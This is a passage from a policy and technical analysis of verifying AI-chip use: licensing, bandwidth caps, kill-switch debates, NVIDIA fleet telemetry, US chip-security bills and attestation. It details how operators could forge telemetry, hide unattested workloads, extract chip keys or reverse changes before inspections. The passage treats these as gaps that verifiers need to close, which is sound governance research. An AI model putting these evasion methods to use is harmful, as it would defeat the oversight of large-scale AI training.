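Ansari mentions a simpler proposal that would permanently halt a chip after a fixed number of operations. However, legal thresholds apply to a whole training run, and a chip can count only its own operations. In a 90-day run of 10^26 operations on 32,200 chips, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A chip running a chatbot at the same rate would perform four times as many in a year, so a cap low enough to stop the training run would also halt the chatbot's chip after three months.

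An issuer of renewable licenses can tell permitted work from forbidden work only if it knows what the chips have been doing. It would have to find out from billing records, classifiers, repeated calculations or inspections, all of which have weaknesses. Licensing therefore still depends on monitoring, but it changes what happens when monitoring fails, because an operator that expels the inspectors will eventually run out of permission to compute.

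How soon chips stop after the issuer ends renewals depends on how much work each license covers. If licenses cover 30 days of work, an operator with 32,200 chips could complete a third of a threshold run after renewals end, and if they cover 90 days, it could complete the whole run. One-day licenses would leave almost no time to cheat, but a one-day failure at the issuer would stop every chip that depended on it.

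### Capping the bandwidth between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the speed of connections between chips, which requires neither a classifier nor a license issuer. A data center would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and a slow connection from the group to everything else. The slow connection would be fast enough for the text that users send and receive, but too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train one model together.

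Suppose each group is capped at sending and receiving 10 megabytes per second. By the earlier estimate, 128 chips could run a model with 70 billion weights on about 370,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that comes to 1.5 megabytes per second, well below the cap. By contrast, to train a model with a trillion weights across many groups, each group would have to send about 2 terabytes after every step. That would take 2.3 days per step, so a run of 100,000 steps would take more than 600 years.

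A group could still train by itself, but it would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations. In 90 days, it could train a 70-billion-weight model on about 950 billion tokens, so the cap would not prevent fine-tuning.

Better training methods are the main threat to such a cap. If developers could reduce communication 500-fold at this scale, as researchers have done with small models, the 600 years would shrink to about 460 days. A further tenfold reduction would bring it to 46 days. The verifier could lower the cap in response, though not far below the 1.5 megabytes per second that legitimate text service needs.

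The cap would also hinder honest operators. Loading a new trillion-weight model into a group would take more than two days, and services that generate video would need much more bandwidth than those that generate text. Slow loading of new weights would also hold back reinforcement learning spread over many groups.

An operator could undo a bandwidth cap that existed only as a setting in its own network equipment. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that the verifier has physical access to the data center and monitors the machines, but it doesn't have to see any code. They think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, which would make a cap much quicker to introduce than a new kind of chip.

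### The dispute over kill switches

In 2025, China's internet regulator demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for Chinese data centers to comply with US export controls. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, denied that the company's chips contain back doors (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*).

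That reply, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argues against American proposals to require built-in controls. Reber writes that a remote switch for disabling chips would be a gift to hackers, because good security avoids any single point whose failure brings down the whole system. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. NVIDIA's GPUs also work in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a sudden shutdown could be dangerous.

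Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using keys held in escrow. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the system, and Reber adds that the government back door was enough to undermine users' confidence.

Much of this argument is about controls that act without the user's knowledge or consent. It applies less well to offline licensing, in which the buyer would know the terms in advance and nobody would need remote access to the chip. A law limited to data-center chips could also leave out the scanners and radar systems.

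The objection about single points of failure is much stronger. A thief with the issuer's private key could give out unlimited licenses. A saboteur who destroyed the key, or kept the issuer offline for long enough, could stop every chip in the system. The issuer's own government could refuse renewals to win a trade dispute or pressure an ally. Requiring signatures from any two of three independent issuers would reduce these risks, since one stolen key or one hostile government wouldn't be enough. Buyers might still prefer chips from a country that doesn't require licenses, and the regulator would then have no control over them.

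Supporters of licensing can answer that ordinary export controls stop working once a chip has been delivered. Ansari points out that these controls depend on knowing who uses a chip after the sale and for what, but provide no way to find out. A smuggled chip now works as well as any other, whereas one that needed a new license every month would be worth little to a buyer who couldn't get one.

Whether that benefit justifies the risk depends on the purpose. A built-in switch adds little to the enforcement of domestic rules, because a government can already fine a company or send police to its data center. It would add far more under an international agreement, where no police force can enter the building. But the fear of sabotage is also greatest there, since a state is unlikely to run its economy on chips that a rival can help to switch off.

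### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

Reber contrasts kill switches with optional software that the user controls. NVIDIA now offers software of this kind for data centers, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 and has since made generally available. A customer installs a program called an agent on its own machines. The agent streams telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can see an inventory of its chips, health warnings and the results of an integrity check based on attestation.

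The readings include power use, utilization, memory bandwidth and the condition of the connections between chips, according to NVIDIA's announcement. Workload classifiers use several of the same readings. TechSpot reports that the dashboard also shows the physical location of the GPUs. NVIDIA has made the agent open source, so customers can check what it collects.

NVIDIA's GPU fleet monitoring service can't stop chips from doing forbidden work. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* describes it as opt-in and read-only, and Wccftech quotes NVIDIA's statement that neither the company nor a remote actor can disable its GPUs.

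NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service also can't find smuggled chips unless the smugglers cooperate. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* says the dashboard covers machines whose GPUs the customer has enrolled, so a chip whose owner never installs the agent won't appear. An honest company could use the service to show a regulator where its chips are. To use it against a dishonest one, a government would have to require enrollment and compare the list of enrolled chips with sales records.

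### US chip-security legislation in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring something stricter. On December 8, 2026, leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included three export-control bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

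One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is more relevant to monitoring because it deals with chips after their sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional employees.

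In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed version as an amendment to the defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted the chips. It could be a regular on-site audit, a reliable company's statement that all the chips are accounted for, or a location check by "ping".

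In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the weak point, since anyone who extracted it could sign replies from somewhere else.

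In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account, and Foster acknowledged that he had nothing in writing.

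Huizenga's text covers where chips are and who has them, and contains no rule about what they compute. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area, but it doesn't ban such controls. Within two years, the Secretary would have to begin annual studies of stronger measures, including ways to prevent unauthorized use of the chips, and estimate the cost of defeating those measures on a large scale. The Secretary could then require the measures that seemed appropriate, so a later regulation could still restrict how exported chips are used.

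## Why is software easier to defeat than hardware when the operator owns the machine?

Proposals for controls inside the chip usually start from the view that an operator can defeat monitoring software too easily. The main argument for this view has three steps:

1. A monitoring program can't observe a chip directly. It asks the software beneath it for a reading and passes on the answer.
2. The operator controls most of the software beneath the program.
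3. The operator can therefore change the answer without changing the work.

The last step explains why forgery reduces performance so much less than disguise, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. They allow for some performance loss from forgery too, but putting a false number in a report doesn't by itself slow any chip.

### One power reading on its way to the verifier

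Suppose a GPU draws 650 watts, and a verifier in another city receives that number a second later. The number passes through about six stages on the way.

| Stage | What happens there | What the verifier takes for granted | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measures the electricity flowing into the GPU | It is the original sensor and misses nothing | The manufacturer builds it; the operator can reach it |
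| GPU firmware | Turns the measurement into a number of watts | It is the manufacturer's own version | The manufacturer signs it |
| Driver | Passes the number to programs on the server | It returns the number it received | Operator |
| Monitoring program | Adds the time and the chip's identity | It is the program the verifier approved | Operator |
| Network | Carries the record out of the building | Nobody replaces the record on the way | Operator, then telecom companies |
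| Verifier's computer | Classifies the record | The classifier works | Verifier |

Each stage receives only what the previous one passes on, so a false number looks the same as a true one. Protecting a later stage therefore doesn't make up for a weak earlier one. For example, the monitoring program could sign every record with a cryptographic key. A valid signature would show that the program sent the record and that nobody altered it afterward. But if the driver had already given the program a false reading of 300 watts, the verifier would receive that false reading with a valid signature.

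Monfared and colleagues describe a real arrangement with this weakness. The server's main processor takes measurements inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data from the operator, but the GPU has no such protection. The processor can then keep a reliable log of what the GPU returned, but it can't ensure that the returned data was accurate.

### Why a better classifier doesn't help

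If an operator can forge telemetry, Gargiulo and Kulp write, "no amount of classifier hardening can detect it".

The reason is that a classifier's answer depends only on the record it receives. If the forged records have the same statistical pattern as records of permitted work, then:

P(alarm | forged record) = P(alarm | permitted work)

The right-hand side is the false-positive rate, which was about 3 percent for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. The verifier could make the classifier flag workloads more readily, but it would then accuse honest operators exactly as often as dishonest ones. A classifier that detects every disguise would do no better here than one that detects half of them.

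The equation assumes a perfect forgery and a verifier with no other evidence. A careless operator might send records that contradict each other, or that add up to far less power than the building's electricity meter shows. The verifier could catch either mistake, though catching the second requires the meter reading as well as the operator's records. Keeping the forgeries consistent across thousands of chips for months would also take some care.

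### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results for operators depend on three guarantees, which software alone can't provide.

The monitoring program has to take its readings from a source the operator can't alter, such as an isolated area at the edge of the GPU's firmware, or firmware that secure boot has checked. In the example above, this protection would cover the whole path from the sensor's output to the monitoring program.

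The transmission needs a signature from a key held in hardware. Each record also needs a nonce, a number used only once, like the random number in the offline-licensing design, to stop an operator from resending old records.

Finally, the operator must not be able to swap the monitoring program for a more permissive one. Secure boot and attestation would have to cover the program, the code that prepares the readings, and the classifier. This is easier if the classifier runs on the verifier's computer, because the operator's machine then needs only a small program to collect and send the data.

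The verifier needs all three guarantees at once. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all three would hold only 73 percent of the time. They probably aren't independent, though, since they all rely on the chip's secret key and the checks that run when the chip starts. An operator who defeated those could undo all three together.

*BARE-AI* (2026), a design for protecting AI models from attackers who flip bits in memory, also depends on the firmware and hardware beneath it being secure. It uses performance monitors built into the chip. If an attacker compromises the trusted firmware, the monitors' settings are exposed and the design adds no protection. A malicious circuit added during the chip's design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on it.

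### Copying a change to every machine

Besides the argument about control, there are arguments about how much effort tampering takes and how likely it is to be caught. Proponents say that an operator can copy a software change to every machine with almost no effort, hide it well and reverse it before an inspection, whereas physical tampering takes work on each chip and may leave marks.

The point about copying has the best support. Data centers already have tools for installing the same software on thousands of servers, and an operator could use them for a forgery as well as for an ordinary update. NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is an actual case of a workaround spreading. Once somebody had written mining software that recovered the lost speed, anyone with an affected card could run a copy. (Shavit cites the limiter as a precedent for the firmware he wants on AI chips, without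 mentioning that miners had defeated it.)

Physical work, by contrast, has to be repeated for each chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a technician needs one day to alter a chip. A team of 100 technicians would then need 322 days to alter all 32,200 chips used in the earlier example of a 90-day training run.

Chip designers could make the work slower still. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers the licensing design with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. An attacker would have to make thousands of very precise edits per chip, and the smallest features on advanced chips are finer than most editing tools can resolve. The paper mainly considers a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock chips in large numbers. Its argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by attacking such a chip because none has been built.

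An attack on hardware can also avoid having to work chip by chip, for example by using a program to exploit a design flaw. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) examines bugs in chip designs that escape the usual checks before manufacture and that software can then exploit. An operator who found such a bug could run the same attack program on every chip of that design.

Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its cryptographic key. The operator has to repeat the extraction for each chip if every chip has its own key, but needs to do it only once if all the chips accept the same secret.

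An operator might also defeat some restrictions by compromising a few devices and leaving nearly all its chips untouched. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss limits on how many chips can work together, and point out that a small number of compromised devices might connect groups that are supposed to be separate.

O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are becoming cheaper. Smaller features and extra layers of metal make tampering harder, but they also make it harder for a defender to find a malicious circuit.

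### Hiding a change from inspectors

If an operator restores the approved software the night before an inspection, the inspectors may find nothing wrong. Shavit plans for a version of this in which the operator installs the required firmware only shortly before the visit. He suggests that chips may need to attest earlier that they are running it, and to reject older firmware that the manufacturer signed before adding logging. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't evidence of how often operators do this or how well it works. A software change can leave a trace if the chip keeps a signed record the operator can't edit.

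Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited access can undermine a chip's attestation and its checks on firmware. He argues that most such attacks would damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the packaging is designed to reveal tampering. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds only limited evidence that protection against tampering works in practice.

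The evidence is particularly limited for AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and need enclosures that let the heat out. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and they want researchers to test the existing protections on high-performance chips before anyone relies on them.

Marks are useful only if somebody looks for them. Random inspections follow the same formula as random checks of a training transcript. If an operator has altered m of its C chips, and inspectors examine s chips and notice the damage on an altered one with probability d, their chance of finding at least one is about:

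P = 1 − (1 − d × m/C)^s

For an operator with 100,000 chips and inspectors who examine 20 of them, this gives:

| Chips altered | Chance of noticing the damage on an altered chip | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 32,200 | 50% | 97% |
| 32,200 | 10% | 48% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| Any number | 0% | 0% |

Even mediocre inspectors can catch an operator who has to alter every chip in a large training run, but they would almost certainly miss one who needs to alter only 100 devices. The last row describes a software change that the operator has fully reversed, which more inspections would not help detect.

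This arithmetic supports Ansari's argument that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. He compares this standard to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. This approach can deter an operator that wants to look compliant, but not one that no longer cares about being found out, perhaps because it is about to leave the agreement.

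### Who controls the root of trust?

Software is often easier to defeat than hardware, but not for most tenants, who can't alter monitoring software that the provider runs in the hypervisor or the host operating system.

Even when the user is only a tenant, how reliable a reading is depends on where it comes from. If the provider collects power readings through a GPU driver in the guest operating system, it relies on the tenant's software, just as a regulator relies on an operator's. Reading the server's power supply through equipment that the tenant can't reach would be more reliable.

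Firmware doesn't fit the contrast well either. It is software, since it consists of instructions that a new file can replace, but an operator usually can't install its own version without the manufacturer's signature. Some firmware is stored in read-only memory and can't be edited digitally after the chip leaves the factory.

Proposals for "hardware" mechanisms often include a lot of software. O'Gara and colleagues use the term for mechanisms that may require only new firmware or drivers, as long as these build on security features already in the chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) raises the possibility of changing export rules on chips through "a simple software update, backed by secure hardware".

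More precisely, how hard a monitor is to defeat depends on who controls the root of trust, the component that every later security check relies on without verifying. In secure boot, the root is typically a small piece of permanent code and a key stored in the chip. That code checks the firmware, the firmware checks the next layer, and so on. Whoever controls the root decides which software the rest of the chain accepts, and so can approve a false monitor. An operator without that control has to find a flaw somewhere in the chain.

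A customer can own an iPhone without controlling its root of trust. A CNAS (2024) primer explains that hardware-backed mechanisms prevent the installation of unauthorized apps, and Apple decides what the phone will accept. Google uses a related method to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers. This helps Google find intruders, but if Google also controls the root of trust, the method gives an outside regulator no protection against Google.

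For AI chips, the vendor is usually the one that approves system software. Baker and colleagues think a verifier who doesn't trust the vendor might be able to take over this role by revoking the vendor's keys. Changing the keys wouldn't remove a flaw the vendor had built into the circuits, so the verifier would also need a way to check the design.

A state that designs and manufactures its own AI chips could control the root of trust in all of them, in which case a hardware security feature would give a foreign verifier little more assurance than software would. Shavit considers a milder case, in which the chipmaker and the operator secretly agree on firmware that can turn off logging. The manufacturer's signature would be genuine, but the verifier would receive an incomplete log.

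### Is forgery really cheap?

Ammann and Dalrymple go further in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, writing that "numerous low-cost methods exist to tamper with" monitoring that has no basis in hardware. They don't name the methods, estimate their cost or cite a source. The essay proposes a research program of about $30 million over three years to develop the hardware alternative, so they have a reason to stress the weakness of software.

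Their conclusion is probably right for an operator, but mainly because of the argument about control. Monfared and colleagues state that a privileged host can forge the counters on current GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether cluster-management software could enforce restrictions without creating easy opportunities to tamper with it.

The two main experiments on evasion, the telemetry study and the study with a current probe, tested disguises and assumed that the operator could forge readings. Neither measured how much work a convincing forgery would take on thousands of machines. The evidence that an operator can forge readings is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the work required.

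### Software is easier to repair

Software has an important advantage over hardware because people can fix it. Rahman and Tajdari retrained their classifier after each round of disguises without having to change any chips. A verifier could send a corrected version to every monitored data center within hours.

*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) points out that hardware flaws may require complicated workarounds, firmware restrictions or a new design. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers can repair some firmware after a sale but usually can't repair the circuits. They illustrate the possible cost of replacement with 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. If a monitoring scheme had a flaw that couldn't be repaired, the flaw might remain until operators bought new chips. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at around three years,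 so ordinary replacement would gradually remove a flaw if the next generation didn't repeat it.

Software monitoring can also start on the chips that operators already have, and O'Gara and colleagues particularly value measures that a verifier can add to existing equipment.

Hardware designers want some of the same flexibility. The IFP essay calls for a special processor whose firmware can receive security updates after installation. But anyone who can update a monitor can also change what it does, so the verifier has to trust whoever signs the updates. An operator who benefits from a flaw may also refuse to install the fix, unless the chip can prove which version it is running.

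Quick repairs help most with mistakes in the monitoring software, such as a classifier that misses a disguised workload, but they don't change who controls the machine. If the operator's driver returns false readings, a new version of the monitoring program will still get its readings from that driver.

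## How much do security features built into the chip repair?

To trust readings from an operator's machine, a verifier needs a part of that machine that the operator can't change. Many AI chips already contain such a part. Manufacturers added it so that customers could rent computers without trusting the cloud provider, and a verifier has a similar problem with an operator. Writing in June 2026 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, Gloria Z examines how far these features would help a verifier.

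### One attestation, from the chip's key to the verifier

Suppose an operator declares that a server runs an approved chatbot service, which includes a small monitoring program. A verifier in another city could check this roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a different secret key in every chip. It also signs certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
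2. When the server starts, permanent code in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to run firmware without one. This is secure boot.
3. Before each layer of software starts, the layer below calculates its hash and adds it to a running record, called the measurement.
4. The chip creates a trusted execution environment and loads the service into it. The chip encrypts the environment's memory with a key that no software can read, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data.
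5. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
6. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version and the nonce. This report is the attestation.
7. The verifier checks the signature, certificates and nonce, looks up whether the firmware version has known flaws, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

The record in step 3 grows by a simple rule, where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

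new record = H(old record ‖ H(next layer))

Software can add to this record but can't set it to a chosen value. If the operator loads an altered driver, the final number will differ from the expected one, and no software loaded afterward can correct it. For step 7, the verifier also needs to know which number the approved source code should produce, which requires a reproducible build.

An AI server contains several chips with their own keys. The main processor creates the environment, and a program inside it can collect a separate attestation from the GPU and send it to the verifier with the processor's. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI privately in the cloud, lists NVIDIA's H100, H200 and GB200 among the chips with this protection, and says that the processor and GPU encrypt the data passing between them.

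Large jobs are harder to cover. In April 2026, Ansari still considered the lack of support for multi-GPU jobs the central limitation. NVIDIA had already announced a system that removes part of this limitation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which according to VentureBeat encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in a rack. But the 32,200 chips in the earlier example of a 90-day training run would fill nearly 450 such racks, so a verifier would still have to establish which racks were working together.

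These features protect most of the path that a power reading takes from the GPU to the verifier:

| Part of the path | What the operator might do | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Alter the sensor or the current reaching it | None of these features |
| GPU firmware | Install its own version | Secure boot |
| Driver and monitoring program, at launch | Load altered versions | Measurement, which the attestation reports |
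| Driver and monitoring program, while running | Change their memory from the host | Trusted execution environment |
| Network | Replace a reading or resend an old one | Signature and nonce |

The approach in the last row works if the monitoring program signs its readings with a key that exists only inside the environment. Both the GPU and the main processor need protection, or the program may sign false readings.

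### What a valid attestation can miss

An attestation covers only what goes into the measurement. Suppose the measurement leaves out a settings file that controls whether the monitoring program keeps a log. A server that keeps logs and one that doesn't would then send identical measurements. Gloria Z thinks omissions like this may be the most likely way for attestation to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which uses trusted execution environments. Omitting start-up options or feature switches causes the same problem.

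Changes to model weights can also go undetected. If a hashing scheme doesn't specify the order of the weights, two models that behave very differently could have the same hash. The remedy is to measure every setting and file that affects the work, but this requires someone to identify them all.

The measurement also covers only the software at launch, and a chatbot server may run for weeks. An operator who found a flaw in the running kernel could replace a program or library without changing the recorded measurement. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces this risk by measuring a small program that runs first. That program enforces a measured configuration file, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. The verifier then has much better evidence of how the service started, but an operator could still attack the kernel later. Developers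 can make such an attack harder by removing everything the service doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing software. They can't easily remove the kernel, because the GPU driver depends on it.

Attestation also does not test whether the approved program works well. If a workload classifier mistakes reinforcement learning for inference, a thousand servers can correctly attest that they are running it, and it will make the same mistake on all of them. When someone discovers a flaw in approved firmware, the verifier has to stop accepting that version at once, even though its signature remains valid.

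The most difficult problem is that anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for any measurement, without even having a chip. *EnclaveX* describes trusted execution environments as moving the root of trust from the cloud provider's software to the vendor's hardware. That suits a hospital that trusts NVIDIA more than its cloud company, but not a Chinese inspector checking an American data center full of NVIDIA chips, or an American inspector checking a Chinese one full of Huawei chips.

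Requiring signatures from several parties would spread the trust among them. Chips could also use a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its circuits, so the manufacturer doesn't have to create and store a key. Ansari cites a warning that these functions need more research before anyone uses them to identify AI chips.

### Work that nobody attests to

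Even a perfect attestation describes only one job. The hypervisor can start a second trusted execution environment on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two environments from each other, so the approved job can't detect the other one. *EnclaveX* points out that these environments leave the cloud provider's software managing the machine. That makes them easy to introduce into existing data centers, but it also lets an operator decide what else runs on the chip.

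Gloria Z calls this difference between attesting one job and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". The essay's example is a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the operator attests to approved work on 99 percent of this capacity and hides the rest, the hidden part performs:

10,000 × 0.01 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, it takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The calculation assumes that the chips run at full speed, and real training is slower.

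| Hidden capacity, in chips | 10^24 operations at full speed | 10^24 operations at 40% utilization | 10^26 operations at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 2.9 days | 289 days |

How much this gap matters therefore depends on the rule. In a data center of this size, a verifier could tolerate 1 percent of the work going unexplained under the 10^26 threshold from the old US executive order, but not under the MIRI threshold. To enforce the MIRI threshold in a data center with 100,000 chips, it would have to account for at least 99.9 percent of the capacity so that a hidden run at full speed would take at least 116 days.

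Baker and colleagues sketch a way to close the gap on known chips. The chip's system software would sign a certificate for every job it ran, and secure boot would stop the operator from replacing that software with a version that skipped some jobs. A missing certificate would then be evidence of a violation. This only works if the operator can't turn secure boot off, and some chips let them. The system software would also have to recognize weights and data the operator had deliberately obscured, which remains unsolved.

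Certificates can't help with chips the verifier doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could refuse to run unapproved work, perhaps through offline licensing, which would make a hidden data center useless. But that protection would also have to withstand an operator with years of undisturbed access to the chips.

### How strong are these features today?

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged, partly from interviews with hardware security experts, that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough for verification. Researchers have repeatedly broken leading companies' versions of such features, sometimes working alone and with little money, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Security features can improve, though. In the early 2010s, iPhone owners could often get around secure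 boot with publicly known methods, but by 2024 those methods worked only on phones that had missed several years of updates.

Some of the weaknesses come from how chipmakers do business. The experts said that chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that it is very hard to persuade them to give up performance for security. Companies that reward people for reporting flaws seldom offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. A more secure design could also delay a new chip, a serious disadvantage when buyers want the fastest one available.

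These features have other weaknesses when used for verification. A verifier may distrust the companies that designed and manufactured the chips, and the operator has the chips in its own building. Chipmakers designed the features mainly for the cloud, where the typical attacker is a dishonest administrator or another customer. Ansari quotes a RAND report that found the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Vera Rubin's encrypted connections extend the same kind of protection to more chips, but a verifier may still distrust the companies that made them, and the operator can still open the rack.

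A flaw in the circuits could also force operators to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at roughly $120 billion. They chose that number of chips because one study estimated that NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-center GPUs in 2023. Replacing all the AI chips now in use would probably cost much more, since the figure covers only about one year's shipments at the 2023 rate.

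Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the existing features might be secure enough, but nobody will know until capable attackers working for a verifier have spent a long time trying to break them. Chipmakers have some commercial reason to improve trusted execution environments, because Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to keep users' data private. But Gloria Z notes that a company gains little from making its product secure against a hostile state.

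Protecting privacy can even make monitoring harder. A GPU's performance counters help a verifier compare declared work with actual work, but they can leak secrets from a trusted execution environment, so a designer who prioritizes privacy may want to hide them.

### Separate modules and open designs

Many of the experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended hardware security modules, which are parts of a chip that handle only keys and security checks. A small, single-purpose circuit is easier to examine than a large one with many functions. NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a system processor with broader duties.

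Open designs would let rival states examine the same circuits. The OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square projects publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebook laptops, already contain such designs. Gloria Z recalls being pessimistic about open hardware until companies began to support these projects. AI chips remain proprietary, but a manufacturer could add an open security module to one without publishing the rest of the chip's design.

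A published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Inspectors would have to scan finished chips and compare the circuits with the design files, and Baker and colleagues treat this comparison as an open research problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests a partial workaround for devices outside the AI chip. The verifier could use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This would make sabotage hard because the factory wouldn't have seen the circuit.

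FPGAs with physical protection are already coming to market. In November 2026, AMD introduced a line of adaptive chips with a second layer of silicon covering the back of the main layer. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reports that the device won't start if someone removes the protective layer or tampers with it. AMD is selling these chips for defense, finance and data-center networking. They aren't substitutes for AI GPUs, but they could perhaps serve in a monitoring device beside a GPU, which is where the most ambitious proposal would put its security processor.

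### FlexHEG

An early description of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), *flex HEGs memo* (2024), proposes a "compliance processor" that a program would have to pass through before the AI chip could run it. The processor would have its own protected clock and would accept new rules only if several parties had signed them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system with two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. In the preferred design, the processor sits on the data path into and out of the AI chip, for example in place of the network card. It could then count the operations in a job that runs on many chips without relying on the AI chips' own reports. The design would be open source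 so that both sides could look for back doors.

The enclosure's required strength depends on what the parties want from it. If they want to verify past work, tampering only has to leave marks that inspectors can find on a sample of chips. If they want to guarantee future behavior, the enclosure also has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the chip's keys. Otherwise, an operator that no longer cared about detection could open the enclosure.

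Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to introduce such a system:

| Change | Can existing chips use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build the processor into the AI chip or its circuit board | No | It takes years and needs the manufacturer's help |
| Add a processor to existing hardware | Yes | An attacker may find it easier to disconnect |
| Change the firmware | Yes | It relies on the chip's existing security |
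| Change only the software | Yes | The operator can easily modify or replace it |

Adding a processor to existing hardware looks like the best compromise. One option is to let the added device read the GPU's memory directly, but current confidential computing, the mode that provides trusted execution environments, blocks outside devices from doing this. NVIDIA might therefore have to change its security features before a verifier could use confidential computing and direct memory access together.

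FlexHEG is still a research project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced about $4.1 million for work on it. That is a small budget for a device meant to withstand attacks by a state. The largest grant, $1.2 million, went to the engineering company Amodo Design, and $461,000 went to TamperSec, which works on protection against tampering. In April 2026, Ansari classed FlexHEG as a plausible technology without a working prototype. Ansari also reports that its proponents now doubt that fully automatic checks on the device are feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

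Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-center construction. With 2027 only weeks away, they will almost certainly miss that target. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into all leading AI chips, and that chips without it would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, chips with FlexHEG would replace those without it sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

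### Which operators would hardware stop?

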